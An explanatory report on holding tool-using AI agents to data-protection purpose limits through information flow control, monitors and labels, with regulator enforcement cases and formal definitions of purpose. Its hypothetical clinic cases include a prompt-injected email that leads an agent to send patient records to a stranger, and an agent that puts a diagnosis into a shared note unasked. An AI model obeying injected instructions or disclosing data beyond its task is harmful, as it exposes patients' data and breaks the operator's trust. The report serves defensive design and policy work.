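# Enforcing purpose restrictions on tool-using AI agents through information flow control

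## Purpose restrictions and how a tool-using agent can break them

Under the purpose limitation rule in data protection law, an organisation that collects personal data for one purpose may not use it for an incompatible one. The rule predates AI agents, programs in which a language model pursues a goal by calling other software, such as a mail server, customer database or booking site, and chooses each step based on the last result. An agent may read from a dozen places and write to several more, often with nobody watching the steps in between. Researchers and companies have therefore turned to information flow control (IFC), a set of computer security techniques that attach restrictions to data and keep them attached as the data moves. They want to know whether IFC can hold an agent to the purpose for which an organisation obtained the data.

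### The rule in European law

In EU law, the rule is in Article 5(1)(b) of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016). An organisation may collect personal data only for "specified, explicit and legitimate purposes", and may not afterwards process it "in a manner that is incompatible with those purposes". This forbids incompatible uses, not all new uses. Archiving in the public interest, scientific or historical research and statistics count as compatible if the safeguards of Article 89(1) are in place. The official text on EUR-Lex includes retrieval, consultation and making data available among its examples of "processing", so an agent that merely opens a patient's file has already processed personal data.

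For other new purposes there is a test in Article 6(4) of *Regulation (EU) 2016/679*. It applies when the new use rests neither on the person's consent nor on a law that meets certain conditions. The organisation must then work out whether the new purpose is compatible with the old one, and must consider, among other things:

- whether any link exists between the old purpose and the new one;
- the context in which it collected the data, especially its relationship with the people concerned;
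- what kind of data it is, with particular attention to special categories such as health data and to criminal records;
- what the new use could mean for those people;
- what safeguards exist, for instance encryption or pseudonymisation (keeping the data apart from whatever would identify the person).

The list is open-ended and gives no weights or threshold. For example, a dental clinic may hold phone numbers to arrange appointments. Calling a patient whose check-up is overdue looks compatible with that purpose, because the link is close and the patient would expect the call. Giving the same number to an advertising company looks incompatible, because the link is weak, the patient gave the number to a dentist, and being on a clinic's list may hint at something about the patient's health. Most people would probably agree on those two cases. A telephone survey about waiting times falls somewhere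 between them, and a person has to decide whether it is compatible before any program can enforce that decision.

The law makes the controller, the body that "determines the purposes and means of the processing", responsible for that decision. For an agent, the controller is usually the organisation that runs it, its operator. Under Article 5(2), the operator must comply with the principles and be able to demonstrate that it does. The UK's Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) makes clear in *Data protection and privacy risks* that the operator cannot pass this duty to the agent.

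The GDPR may soon change. The European Commission proposed amendments in November 2025 as part of a package called the Digital Omnibus. The member states agreed on their negotiating position in October 2026 (White, *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*), but the European Parliament had not yet settled its own.

### Minimisation, confidentiality and access control

Three other ideas sit close to purpose limitation, and an operator can satisfy any of them while breaking it.

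Data minimisation, in Article 5(1)(c) of the GDPR, limits how much data an organisation may process for a given purpose. A receptionist who opens a patient's whole treatment history to move an appointment by an hour has a proper purpose but uses more data than the task requires. Data minimisation is tied to purpose limitation, because an organisation must specify a purpose before it can judge which data is necessary.

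Confidentiality comes under Article 5(1)(f), which requires appropriate security against unauthorised or unlawful processing and against accidental loss. If a thief takes an unencrypted laptop containing the patient list, the clinic may well have failed on security without using the data for a new purpose. The clinic can also use the data for a new purpose without a failure of security, for example by sending phone numbers to an advertiser over a secure connection.

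Access control is a technique for deciding which person or program may perform which operation on which object. A receptionist needs permission to read patients' phone numbers, and with that same permission can either call a patient or copy the number onto a marketing list. Much of the control that companies now place on agents works this way. For example, according to *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026), permissions on Amazon's cloud restrict which categories of tools an agent may call. Such permissions don't specify the purpose for which the agent may call a tool.

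Some newer designs do check the reason for an action. *Intent-Governed Tool Authorization for AI Agents* (2026) describes a mechanism that turns the user's current request into a short-lived certificate, which limits the agent to those of its existing tools whose effects the request justifies. The paper acknowledges that the certificate supports a decision about one action and does not prove that later uses of the data a tool returns will fit a privacy purpose. The mechanism also treats "purpose" as the task a user has just authorised, whereas in the GDPR's sense it is the use that the operator announced to the people whose data it holds. The two usually agree, but when they differ, a check against the user's task can approve something that the law forbids.

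### The agent loop and the points of control

Spain's data protection authority, the AEPD, defines an AI agent in *Agentic Artificial Intelligence from the Perspective of Data Protection* (2026) as a system that uses language models to meet a goal. In practice, it runs in a loop. Software first assembles a text containing the operator's standing instructions, the user's request and a description of each tool. The model takes in this text and outputs a tool call, which consists of a tool's name and the values to pass to it, such as the calendar and a date. Ordinary software carries out the call and adds the result to the text. The model then uses the longer text to produce the next call, and the loop continues until it outputs a final answer. In this simple form, the text collects material from every place the agent has looked. Webber, in *Managing agents in the age of agentic AI*, lists customer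 records, transaction logs, session history and bought-in data among the usual sources, and warns that an agent that recombines them can easily go beyond the purposes people were told about.

A source is a place where data enters the agent, and a sink is a place where data leaves it or has an effect. Navaie, in *From Rights to Runtime*, calls these ingress and egress. Data comes in through user input and internal reads, and goes out when a tool call passes the gateway to other services. As the AEPD points out, a call to an internet service is in effect a partial output to the outside world. This sink is easy to overlook because the user sees only the final answer, but the call may carry personal data. When an agent searches a hotel's website, for example, the hotel learns something from the query. Memory is both a sink, when the agent saves a note, and a source, when the agent reads it back.

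In a prompt injection, someone plants text in material that an agent reads, and the model follows it as an instruction. Models are vulnerable to this because the operator's orders and a stranger's email reach them in the same form, and nothing in the text reliably makes the model treat the first as a command and the second as information. Navaie advises developers to treat all incoming content and tool results as untrusted, and to check the model's output against a strict format before any call goes ahead.

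A label is a tag on a piece of data that records where the data came from or what restriction it carries, for instance "patient data, appointments only". IFC copies the label onto everything derived from the data and checks it before anything reaches a sink. Taint tracking is the part that carries labels forward while a program runs. Checking each tool call separately is not enough, because calls that are allowed individually can break a restriction in combination. In a case study in *ToolGuardian* (2026), an agent reads a sensitive database and then updates a project held by an outside service. The rules allow each step alone, and the system refuses the workflow only because a further rule forbids that sequence unless someone has declared the flow safe. *Runtime Compliance Verification for AI Agents* (2026) also checks sequences, in this case against the GDPR. It turns an agent's run into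 a list of events, each marked with data categories and purposes, and tests purpose limitation over the list as it grows, which a filter that looks at one message at a time cannot do. ToolGuardian's rule, as described, considers only the order of the two steps, so it could block an update that contains nothing from the database. Labels would allow a more precise check if they could be preserved as data passes through the model, but whether they can is a hard question.

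A reference monitor is software outside the model that every controlled action must pass through and that can refuse any of them. It has to be outside because an instruction in the model's context, such as "never send records to strangers", is only text, and injected text can compete with it. Navaie sketches a small monitor for a travel agent. Before a call goes out, the monitor checks whether the proposed use is compatible with the declared purpose, whether the purpose needs the requested fields, and whether the data may go to that destination and region. When the agent tries to send a city, dates and a passport number to a hotel service in the EU, the monitor removes the passport number and lets the call through. If no rule matches the purpose and the destination, the monitor blocks the call.

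Such a gate receives the purpose as an input, so some other part of the system has to supply the right one. The gate also acts only at its own boundary. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) explains in more technical terms that a monitor's position determines which operations it can observe and which effects it can stop. For example, a gate on outgoing calls cannot observe what the hotel later does with the dates.

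### The three clinic cases

Suppose the dental clinic installs an agent. The clinic has told its patients that it uses their data only to arrange appointments. The agent can read the calendar, the patient records and the clinic's email, which are its sources. It can also send email, save notes and upload phone numbers to an advertising service, which are its sinks. The clinic might have connected the advertising tool for people who signed up to hear about offers, since one agent can serve several kinds of processing in the same organisation, as the AEPD notes. Three things then go wrong on three different days, and these cases are the test for every mechanism discussed from here on.

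In case one, an email that appears to be about a booking also contains an instruction to send patient records to a stranger's address. The agent reads the email, opens the records and sends them. It needs all three tools for legitimate work, so a permission list that only names tools would allow each call. The wrongdoer is an outsider, and the clinic is both a victim and legally responsible, so it has strong reason to want a monitor that works and to configure it strictly.

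The second case has no attacker. A patient asks for a later slot, and the agent opens the record to see how long the treatment takes, then saves a note about the change. The model includes a diagnosis in the note, though nobody asked for one, and the clinic's marketing staff read those notes. The data hasn't left the clinic, but the clinic has made health data available to people whose work has nothing to do with appointments. Making data available counts as processing, whether or not anyone in marketing acts on it. The ICO lists this among the risks of more autonomous systems, which may re-purpose information that an organisation collected for something else.

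Here the fault lies in the model's behaviour, and perhaps in the clinic's decision to keep one pool of notes for everybody. The clinic would still like to prevent the disclosure, but the tool call looks ordinary, with no suspicious email or strange address for its monitor to detect. The only problem is a few words of free text that should not be there. To refuse the call, the monitor would need data showing that those words came from the treatment record and who reads the notes.

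In case three, the clinic itself tells the agent to upload its patients' phone numbers so that the advertising service can show them offers for tooth whitening. The patients have not agreed to this. The agent follows the instruction correctly, and the data goes to a company the clinic chose. The operator is the wrongdoer because it is putting old data to a new use, which looks hard to defend under the factors in Article 6(4).

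Sending records to a stranger fits neither sense of declared purpose, since it is not part of handling a booking and does not match what the clinic told its patients. The upload fits only the first sense. It is exactly the task the user authorised, so a certificate drawn from the current request would presumably cover it. Only a check against what the clinic told its patients would catch it.

The clinic also runs the monitor that would make that check. It writes the monitor's rules, so it can add one that permits the upload, or it can temporarily switch the monitor off. The monitor may still stop an employee who acts against the clinic's policy, and its log may later show an investigator what happened, provided the clinic has kept the log and not altered it. But the monitor cannot stop a clinic that has decided to allow the upload. To prevent that, patients depend on someone outside the clinic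 with the power to inspect it and impose a penalty.

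## What regulators have enforced on purpose limitation

Regulators have penalised companies, sometimes heavily, for using personal data for new purposes, but seldom for that alone. They usually bring a second charge, such as making a misleading statement, failing to obtain consent or offering an opt-out that did not work. The companies in these cases ran advertising systems, sold data, built a chatbot or kept a test database. On AI agents, data protection authorities have mostly published guidance, and one has obtained promises from several companies.

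### Phone numbers given for account security

The United States has no general federal rule on purpose limitation. The country's consumer protection agency, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), relies instead on Section 5 of the FTC Act, which prohibits unfair or deceptive business practices. If a company states one reason for requesting data but does not disclose another, the FTC can treat the omission as deception.

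Facebook's case concerned phone numbers that users provided for two-factor authentication, in which the site texts a code to the user's phone at login. Facebook offered this option from May 2011 and required a phone number for it until May 2018. According to the U.S. Department of Justice (2019), which sued on the FTC's behalf, Facebook told users on one sign-up screen that it needed the number to text security codes. A page with more information listed three reasons for adding a number: securing the account, contacting friends more easily, and regaining access after trouble logging in. Neither the screen nor the page mentioned that Facebook also used the numbers for advertising.

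Outside researchers had discovered this before the lawsuit. In *Investigating sources of PII used in Facebook's targeted advertising* (2019), Venkatadri, Lucherini and colleagues studied the interface through which advertisers upload contact details and choose whom to reach. They found a way to check whether an advertiser could use a given phone number or email address to target a user, and tried it on test accounts with every relevant privacy control at its strictest. Advertisers could target users through phone numbers given for two-factor authentication and through contact details that appeared only in a friend's uploaded address book. Gizmodo's *FTC to Accuse Facebook of Using 2FA Numbers for Ads* (2019) connected the FTC's charge to this study. The researchers needed no access to Facebook's internal systems because the advertising service was a sink that anyone with an advertiser's account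 could probe, but most re-use inside a company is much harder to detect.

The $5 billion that Facebook agreed to pay is a poor guide to the penalty for misusing phone numbers. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Plaintiff’s Consent Motion for Entry of Stipulated Order for Civil Penalty* (2019), the FTC based its calculation on about 900 million views of web pages with allegedly deceptive statements about privacy, counting each view as a breach of an order Facebook had accepted in 2012. A separate count covered the phone numbers and alleged deception under Section 5, not a breach of the 2012 order. Facebook neither admitted nor denied the allegations.

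The settlement also replaced the 2012 order with a stricter one that lasts 20 years. Facebook must send the government a privacy review for every new or modified product, accept an independent assessor whom the government approves, and have its chief executive certify compliance each year. It also may not use phone numbers for advertising if its source-tagging system identifies them as given for account security. This ban depends on the tags, because once numbers from several sources are in one database, an advertising system can exclude the right ones only if there is a record of where each came from. Facebook had no such records for much of the user data it had released to outside developers. When it tried in 2018 to find out what they had done with the data, it could not establish where most of it had gone, partly because, according to the U.S. Department of Justice, it had no organised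 system or technical means of tracking it.

Twitter did much the same with contact details from at least May 2013 to September 2019. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Complaint for Civil Penalties, Permanent Injunction, Monetary Relief, and Other Equitable Relief* (2022), about 2 million people gave Twitter a phone number for two-factor authentication, and about 37 million gave a number or email address in case they lost their password. About 104 million more gave contact details when Twitter asked them to prove who they were, for instance after it had detected suspicious activity on their accounts. Advertisers could upload their own marketing lists or import lists from data brokers such as Acxiom, and Twitter matched these against the details it held. Twitter disclosed the practice in late 2019.

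Twitter paid $150 million, again for both deception and breaking an earlier order. The FTC said the settlement would also bar Twitter from profiting from the deceptively collected data and require it to tell users what it had done, offer login protection that doesn't need a phone number, and restrict employees' access to personal data.

One count in the Twitter complaint comes close to purpose limitation in the European sense. Twitter had joined Privacy Shield, a scheme that let American companies receive personal data from Europe if they certified that they followed certain principles. One principle forbade companies from using data in ways incompatible with the purpose of collection, unless the person later authorised it. The U.S. Department of Justice argued that advertising was incompatible with account security, that no user had authorised it, and that Twitter's certification was therefore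 false. The legal wrong was still deception, so the count depended on Twitter having promised to follow the principles. A company that had told users from the start that it might use their phone numbers for "security and other business purposes" would have been harder to pursue this way.

After the settlement, Twitter's chief privacy officer, Damien Kieran, said the details "may have been inadvertently used for advertising", according to the Free Speech Project's *Twitter pays $150 million settlement for breaking privacy rules*. If so, labeling the details and checking the labels at the advertising system might have prevented the misuse, since nobody at Twitter would have wanted to override the check. The government was more skeptical, pointing out that advertising brought in $2.99 billion of Twitter's $3.4 billion revenue in 2019, which gave the company a reason to continue. If Twitter acted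 on that motive, it could also have removed the check.

### Health articles and driving data in California

The California Consumer Privacy Act (CCPA) contains a purpose limitation rule, so the state's Attorney General does not have to find a broken promise first. The earlier of two recent cases was against Healthline, a website with articles on illness and treatment. It sent advertising companies the titles of articles that visitors had read, and an advertiser might infer from a title that the visitor had the disease it mentioned. As HIPAA Journal reports, the Attorney General alleged two uses that readers would not expect: targeted advertising, and the inferences that other companies could draw from what someone had read. Under the second allegation, Healthline was at fault for passing on data that let others draw these inferences, even if it drew none itself.

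Investigators gathered evidence by using Healthline's site as a visitor would. They opted out through a link at the foot of the page, the cookie banner and a browser signal called Global Privacy Control. Kelley Drye's *California AG focuses on contracts, opt-outs, and consumer disclosures in Healthline settlement* (2025) reports that 82 pixels (small pieces of code that report a visit to another company) or other tags associated with advertising companies still fired after all three opt-outs. It also reports that the complaint combined the purpose limitation charge with charges that Healthline had ignored opt-outs and that its contracts with other companies lacked the required data protection terms. Healthline agreed to pay $1.55 million, which WilmerHale's *California AG Issues Largest Monetary Penalty in Most Recent CCPA Enforcement Action* (2025) described as the largest CCPA penalty up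 to then. The settlement became final on 28 July 2025, according to Goodwin's *CA AG’s $1.55M Healthline Settlement* (2025).

A larger settlement, with General Motors (GM), followed within a year. The California Attorney General's *Consumers Must Be in the Driver's Seat* (2026) announced on 8 May 2026 that GM would pay $12.75 million over the sale of location and driving data from hundreds of thousands of Californians. GM had collected the data through OnStar, a subscription service in its cars, and *The New York Times* had publicized the sales in 2024. Drivers had reason to think GM would use the data only to run the service. White & Case's *California announces landmark US $12.75 million CCPA settlement with General Motors* notes that GM's privacy policy denied selling driving or location data. But GM sold it to data brokers that intended to resell it for setting insurance rates, and reportedly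 made about $20 million from the sales nationwide.

The state charged GM with breaking both the purpose limitation and the data minimisation rules. The two breaches were connected because GM kept the data long after OnStar needed it, so it still had the data to sell. Loeb & Loeb's *Unpacking California's Record CCPA Settlement with GM over Connected Vehicle Data Sales* (2026) lists remedies that deal with both breaches, including a five-year ban on sales to consumer reporting agencies, the deletion of certain retained data, and privacy assessments that GM must submit to the state. The settlement required court approval.

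California's officials called the GM settlement their first data minimisation case. They had already brought a purpose limitation case against Healthline. Cases of both kinds are recent and few. DLA Piper's *California's GM Settlement* (2026) describes data minimisation as historically among the "most articulated and least enforced" principles in privacy law, and the description would fit purpose limitation about as well.

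### Broad consent and data taken from the web

A company may try to get around purpose limitation by describing its purpose so broadly that almost any use fits. South Korea's Personal Information Protection Commission dealt with such an attempt in April 2021. Scatter Lab, a Seoul start-up, ran apps that analyzed people's relationships from private chats they uploaded. It then used about 9.4 billion messages from some 600,000 users to develop Lee Luda, a chatbot with the persona of a young woman. The company withdrew Luda within weeks of its launch, after complaints that some of its replies were offensive and others seemed to contain real people's details.

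Scatter Lab's users had accepted terms that mentioned the development of new services. The regulator decided that this did not cover using their messages for the chatbot Luda, because people seeking relationship advice could not have foreseen that use. It imposed penalties of about 103 million won (roughly $93,000) for this and several other violations. The reasoning matters for agents because their operators are tempted to declare purposes as broad as "assisting our customers".

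Clearview AI, an American company, copied photographs of faces from public websites and built a search engine from them for police forces. The people in the photographs had never given them to Clearview, so Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, had no purpose stated by Clearview to hold it to. The Garante instead compared the search engine with people's reasons for putting their pictures online, and found a breach of purpose limitation. It also found that Clearview lacked a legal basis, had not properly informed people and had set no limit on how long it kept the data. In February 2022 the Garante fined the company €20 million and ordered it to delete the data of people in Italy. The same problem may arise with an agent that gathers personal details from web pages, because the relevant purpose could be one that its operator never wrote down.

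### The Digi ruling

These decisions are of little help with uses closer to the original purpose. The EU Court of Justice considered such a use in October 2022, in *Digi* (case C-77/21). After a server fault in April 2018, Digi, a Hungarian internet and television provider, copied the data of about a third of its household customers into a test database and kept the copy after the tests. In September 2019 an ethical hacker accessed the details of about 322,000 people and told the company, which reported the breach. The Hungarian authority fined Digi 100 million forints. Digi challenged the fine, and the Hungarian court asked the EU court whether the copy had been lawful.

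The Court's answer on purpose limitation favoured Digi, though it left the final assessment to the Hungarian court. It looked for a concrete, logical and sufficiently close link between the reason for collecting the data and the later use, and asked whether the later use departed from what customers could legitimately expect. Testing and correcting errors in a customer database had such a link with serving the customers, because the errors could disrupt the service they paid for. But the Court held that Digi could not keep the copy for longer than the tests required.

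So a copy can be lawful when it is made and unlawful some months later, even if nobody has used it for anything new. An agent that saves customer details in a temporary note creates the same kind of copy. To apply the ruling to that note, the system would need a record of why the agent made it and when that reason ended, as well as the label "customer service".

### How often purpose is the main ground

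It is hard to tell how often GDPR fines rest mainly on Article 5(1)(b). The law firm CMS's Enforcement Tracker, a widely used public list, sorts fines by type of violation but puts breaches of the general principles in a single category, so its category totals don't separate purpose limitation from minimisation, accuracy and the other principles.

None of the penalties described so far rested on purpose limitation alone. The American federal cases were about deception. Healthline also ignored opt-outs, GM also kept data too long, Scatter Lab lacked valid consent, and Clearview had no legal basis. Purpose limitation was the main ground in a simpler case from May 2019, when Belgium's data protection authority fined a mayor €2,000. He had taken the email addresses of residents who contacted him about a planning matter and used them to send an election message.

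Breaches of purpose limitation overlap with other breaches partly because of how the law is written. An organisation that uses data in a way it never announced has probably also failed to inform people, and it may lack consent or any other legal basis for the new use. Those failures are easier to prove. A regulator can compare a sign-up screen with an advertising product, or check whether a consent box existed, but to argue that a new use is incompatible with the original purpose, it must weigh the open-ended factors in Article 6(4). When both arguments are available, a regulator has little reason to rely on the harder one. The number of fines that cite purpose limitation is therefore a weak guide to how often organisations break the rule.

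### What regulators have told companies about agents

Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC) supervises many of the largest technology companies under the GDPR because their European headquarters are in Ireland. According to its *DPC statement on AI agents*, published on 4 December 2026, several unnamed companies had planned to train their AI models on data that agents and similar tools extracted from users' private message services. After discussions with the DPC, the companies committed not to do so.

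The plan would have used one flow of data for two purposes. A user gives an agent access to their mailbox so that it can find a flight confirmation, for example. The company that supplies the agent would then have kept what the agent read and used it to build a product. The DPC told the companies that training on private communications does not comply with the GDPR. It was also concerned about the user's correspondents, who have authorised neither purpose and probably do not know that the user has an agent.

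Several of the companies gave similar commitments about special category data, such as health data. All these promises were obtained in advance, without a fine or a formal finding against a named company. The statement covers only training and does not address what an agent may do with one correspondent's messages while carrying out a task for another. The promises are also difficult to verify from outside. The researchers who examined Facebook could get an answer by testing one phone number at a time, but tests of a trained model seldom show as clearly whether a particular email was in its training data. The DPC has said it will work to ensure the companies keep their promises and will take further action where necessary.

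Purpose limitation has been less prominent in the Data Protection Commission's wider work on AI. Between 2021 and 2025, the regulator dealt with companies over about 180 AI products and services, including agents, and it named lawful basis, transparency, data minimisation and the protection of children as the areas of significant improvement (Data Protection Commission, 2026). Its full account of that work, *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Innovation* (2026), has chapters on transparency, legal basis, the right to object, minimisation, children and automated decisions, but none on purpose limitation. Those chapters may well address purpose, especially the one on minimisation.

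Some of the regulator's other cases address purpose directly. It opened an inquiry into the company behind the social network X over the use of Europeans' posts to train the Grok models. McCann FitzGerald's *DPC Annual Report 2025* explains that the inquiry covers purpose limitation, lawfulness and transparency. The regulator also reviewed OpenAI's data protection impact assessment for its ChatGPT Agent before the EU launch. Outside AI, IAPP's *Key takeaways from Ireland's DPC annual report* mentions investigations in 2024 into organisations that had used health data for a purpose other than the original one. Those investigations are closer to the dental clinic's situation than any case about training.

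Denmark's data protection authority, Datatilsynet, has found that employers' guidelines failed to prevent a series of data breaches by human employees, a finding that may also matter for agents. Its notice of 1 December on unintended use of personal data in AI, *Skærpet fokus på utilsigtet brug af personoplysninger i AI* (2026), describes breach reports from companies and public bodies. Staff had uploaded documents or pasted personal data into publicly available AI tools, against their employers' guidelines. Most of the employers had put their guidelines in writing and tried to make staff aware of them.

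The authority had also examined the municipality of Kerteminde, which allowed its staff to use only one AI tool and forbade them to enter personal data in it. Datatilsynet closed the case without further action, but stressed that instructions and prohibitions will generally not be enough to deal with the risk. It wants organisations that handle a lot of personal data to add technical measures where possible and to check that they work, for example by logging how staff use AI and inspecting samples. It would be a stretch to treat this as a rule about agents, but an operator who relies on a sentence in a model's instructions resembles an employer who relies on a staff handbook, and might expect a similar response from this regulator.

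Spain's February 2026 guidance deals directly with agents, and its most specific advice on purpose concerns memory. The AEPD describes two extremes: an organisation can keep everything an agent remembers in one large store and let the agent choose what to use, or it can divide the store by type of processing, then by case, then by user. The AEPD accepts compromises between these, but asks organisations at least to keep the contexts of different kinds of processing separate. For example, login details that a user supplied for one purpose should not be accessible when the agent is working on another.

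In the clinic, a divided memory would prevent the failure in case two, where appointment notes reached the marketing staff. It would do so without assessing the contents of each note. But it can only separate whole compartments. If the marketing staff had a legitimate reason to read some appointment notes, the clinic would again need a way to tell a diagnosis from a change of time.

The AEPD also warns that when one agent serves several kinds of processing, its language model may log the prompts from all of them, combining data that the organisation had kept separate. Someone may then use that data for another purpose, such as adjusting a model. The log can also help the organisation show what its agent did, so an operator that keeps it as evidence of compliance has to apply purpose limitation to it as well.

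In Britain, the ICO is concerned that organisations will define an agent's purpose too broadly to cover everything it might do. It advises them to specify a purpose for each stage of development and use, and not to give an agent access to information merely because it might be useful one day. This advice is hard to reconcile with how people sell and use general assistants, which are attractive because nobody has to list their tasks beforehand. The ICO acknowledges that it is unclear which technical measures will allow agents to be effective while processing data appropriately, and whether organisations will be able to monitor a growing number of agents without using other agents as supervisors.

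### Proposals to change the rule

The EU's proposed Digital Omnibus would make a limited change to the rule on further use. Under the European Commission's text, an organisation could rely on the existing allowance for archiving in the public interest, research and statistics without going through the compatibility factors in Article 6(4). The proposal's definition of scientific research allows for a commercial interest, so a company that develops an AI product from old customer data might argue that it is doing research. The change would not help justify the clinic's upload of phone numbers to an advertising service, because that could not count as research.

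By contrast, in *Updating Purpose Limitation for AI* (2025), Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier want to extend purpose limitation to trained models. They argue that the present rule becomes less effective after training because the model may no longer count as personal data. Its owner can then sell it or put it to a new use, even one that affects people's lives. For example, a hospital might train a model on patients' voices to detect depression, and an employer might later use it to screen job applicants. The patients agreed to the first use, and the training data did not include the applicants. Under Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier's proposal, organisations could train, use and pass on a model only for purposes compatible with the one for which they obtained the training data.

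The proposal makes sense for a model that does one thing. It is much harder to apply to a general-purpose language model that runs an agent, because people use the same model to write poems, move appointments and check contracts. A purpose broad enough to cover all these uses would exclude almost nothing, which is the practice the ICO warns against. A narrow purpose would rule out general-purpose models, which lawmakers may not want. The rule would also be difficult to enforce once a company has released a model's weights for download, because the company no longer controls what others do with them. Even if lawmakers solved these problems, the rule would govern what goes into a model and what the model is for, but not what an agent may do with the records it opens during a task.

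### How the clinic cases compare

Most of these penalties were for conduct like that in the clinic's third case, in which the operator itself puts old data to a new use. Twitter is the closest match because it also took phone numbers that people had given for a practical reason and used them to show advertisements. GM similarly sold data about its drivers. The new uses earned both companies money, and GM reportedly earned more from the sales than the amount of the Californian penalty, although the income was nationwide and the penalty covered one state.

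The closest parallel to case two, the agent's own overreach, is the Danish breach reports. Nobody attacked those organisations, and staff pasted personal data into AI tools against their employers' wishes. The regulator gave advice and closed the file, whereas Twitter and GM paid penalties. None of these examples closely matches case one, in which an outsider steals records through an injected instruction. Digi did have an intruder, but the EU court had to decide whether Digi could make and keep the copy. In case one, a regulator would probably start with the duty to keep data secure.

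The cases also came to light in different ways. Tests of Facebook's advertising interface revealed its practice, Healthline's was visible in a browser, a newspaper reported GM's, and an ethical hacker found Digi's. Only Twitter appears to have disclosed its own practice, after about six years. The clinic's patients would have less evidence. They might see an advertisement for tooth whitening, but they could not test the clinic's agent from outside or tell which tool call, if any, had led to the advertisement.

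## What it means for an action to serve a purpose

An investigator at the clinic who had a complete log of the agent's tool calls would still have to decide which calls were for arranging appointments. The log might record that the agent sent a phone number to a certain service at a certain time, but not why, and the same call could serve several purposes. Before software can enforce a purpose restriction, someone has to define what it means for an action to serve a purpose, precisely enough for a program to test.

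Researchers have defined purpose in several ways since the early 2000s. Some treat it as a name attached to data, while others define it by the plan behind an action, a fixed procedure, or the social setting in which information is shared. The clinic's declared purpose is arranging appointments, as it announced to its patients.

### Names attached to data and requests

Byun, Bertino and Li (2005), in *Purpose Based Access Control of Complex Data for Privacy Protection*, arrange the names of purposes in a tree, with the most general at the top. Each piece of data carries a set of allowed purposes and a set of prohibited ones, and each request for data states one purpose. Allowing a purpose also allows every purpose below it in the tree. Prohibiting a purpose also prohibits every purpose above or below it, and a prohibition overrides a permission.

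Suppose the clinic's tree has "running the practice" at the top, with "appointments" and "marketing" beneath it, and "our own offers" and "outside advertising" under marketing. If a phone number may be used for "running the practice" but is prohibited for "outside advertising", a request to use it for appointments succeeds and a request to use it for outside advertising fails. A request to use it for "marketing" also fails, because marketing lies above a prohibited purpose. This prevents anyone from getting round a prohibition by stating a vaguer purpose, which is useful because regulators have often found stated purposes too broad.

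The method's weakness is that users state their own purpose, and the system checks only that their role entitles them to claim it. An administrator can add conditions, such as accepting the claim only from staff with a particular duty between 9 am and 5 pm. But an employee who may claim "appointments" can still do so while copying numbers for some other use. In case one, where an email tells the agent to send patient records to a stranger, the agent could open those records under "appointments" and pass the check. Tschantz, Datta and Wing (2011), in *On the Semantics of Purpose Requirements in Privacy Policies*, add that the method gives no guidance on which purposes belong to which role.

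The name of a purpose can also be too vague to settle a dispute. De Masellis, Ghidini and Ranise (2015), in *A Declarative Framework for Specifying and Enforcing Purpose-aware Policies*, give the example of a company that collects email addresses for "communication" and then uses them for both billing and marketing, although most customers would want only billing. Later designs refine the tree of purposes, including one described in *Lawful and Accountable Personal Data Processing with GDPR-based Access and Usage Control* (2025) that lets a purpose sit under several broader ones. This changes how the names relate to each other, but someone still has to decide what each name covers.

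### A place in a plan

Tschantz and colleagues define an action as being for a purpose if the actor chose it while planning to achieve that purpose. To make this testable, they describe the actor's situation as a Markov decision process, a standard mathematical model of choice under uncertainty. It consists of a set of states, the available actions, the probability that each action leads from one state to another, and a reward for each action in each state, which measures how much the action advances the purpose. A discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count less.

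A plan assigns an action to every state. If the plan chooses action a in state s, the value of that state is

V(s) = r(s, a) + γ · Σ P(s′) · V(s′)

where r is the immediate reward, P(s′) is the probability that s′ comes next, and the sum runs over all possible next states. A plan is optimal if no other plan gives any state a higher value.

In their main example, a physician sends a patient's record to a private X-ray analysis practice that the physician also owns. The rules allow this only for treatment. In the model, an X-ray lets the physician make a diagnosis at once with probability 0.9. Otherwise the physician has to send the record to the practice, whose test succeeds with probability 0.8. A diagnosis has a reward of 12. Someone planning only for treatment would send the record only after an unclear X-ray, because sending it after a clear one would delay the diagnosis and reduce its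 discounted value.

Discounting does not catch a useless step that comes after the last reward, such as sending the record once the diagnosis is made. Tschantz and colleagues therefore reject an optimal plan if leaving out some of its steps gives another optimal plan. They call the remaining plans non-redundant. This is weaker than requiring every action to be necessary. If two specialists are equally good, the physician doesn't need to consult either one in particular, but sending the record to one of them is still for treatment.

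The clinic's agent is a simpler example, with invented numbers. Without a message, 80% of patients attend their appointments. A reminder raises attendance to 92%, and uploading phone numbers to the advertising service leaves it at 80%. If the reward is the improvement over doing nothing, the reminder is worth 0.12 and the upload 0. With a discount factor of 0.9, the best plan is to send the reminder and stop, which is worth 0.12. If the agent uploads the numbers first, the reminder's benefit comes one step later and is worth 0.9 × 0.12 = 0.108. If it uploads them afterwards, the total stays at 0.12 but the upload is redundant. Therefore, no acceptable plan for appointments includes the upload.

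That result depends on the numbers that the model's author chooses. Suppose the clinic wrote the model and assumed that an upload after the reminder raises attendance by another tenth of a percentage point, because patients who see the clinic's advertisements are less likely to forget their appointments. The upload would then be part of the best plan. The method is more convincing if an independent auditor writes the model rather than the operator.

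### What an audit can decide

Privacy policies contain two kinds of rule about purpose: those that allow an action only for a listed purpose, and those that forbid an action for a particular purpose. To check either kind, the auditor works out every behaviour that an ideal planner for the named purpose might show and compares the log with those behaviours.

| Rule | The log fits no such behaviour | The log fits at least one |
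|---|---|---|
| Only for appointments | The agent broke the rule | Undecided |
| Not for marketing | The agent obeyed the rule | Undecided |

The undecided cases arise because different purposes can lead to the same actions. After an unclear X-ray, a physician sends the record to the private practice whether they care only about treatment or only about the fee. Tschantz and colleagues consider it practically impossible to prove that someone obeyed an "only for" rule. For "not for" rules, they suggest that auditors investigate only behaviour that fits the forbidden purpose and no allowed one. The clinic's upload is an example, since it fits a plan for marketing and no plan for appointments.

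In *Formalizing and Enforcing Purpose Restrictions in Privacy Policies* (2012), Tschantz, Datta and Wing presented and implemented a revised algorithm. It checks the log one action at a time and reports a mismatch if a better action was available or the action contributed nothing. They applied it to when a physician may read records held by a regional health exchange. If a typical patient had a 1 in 10,000 chance of being the next to seek treatment, reading that patient's record was justified only if it would improve treatment about 9,700 times as much as studying general medical literature. A similar calculation would count against an agent that opens records in case they prove useful.

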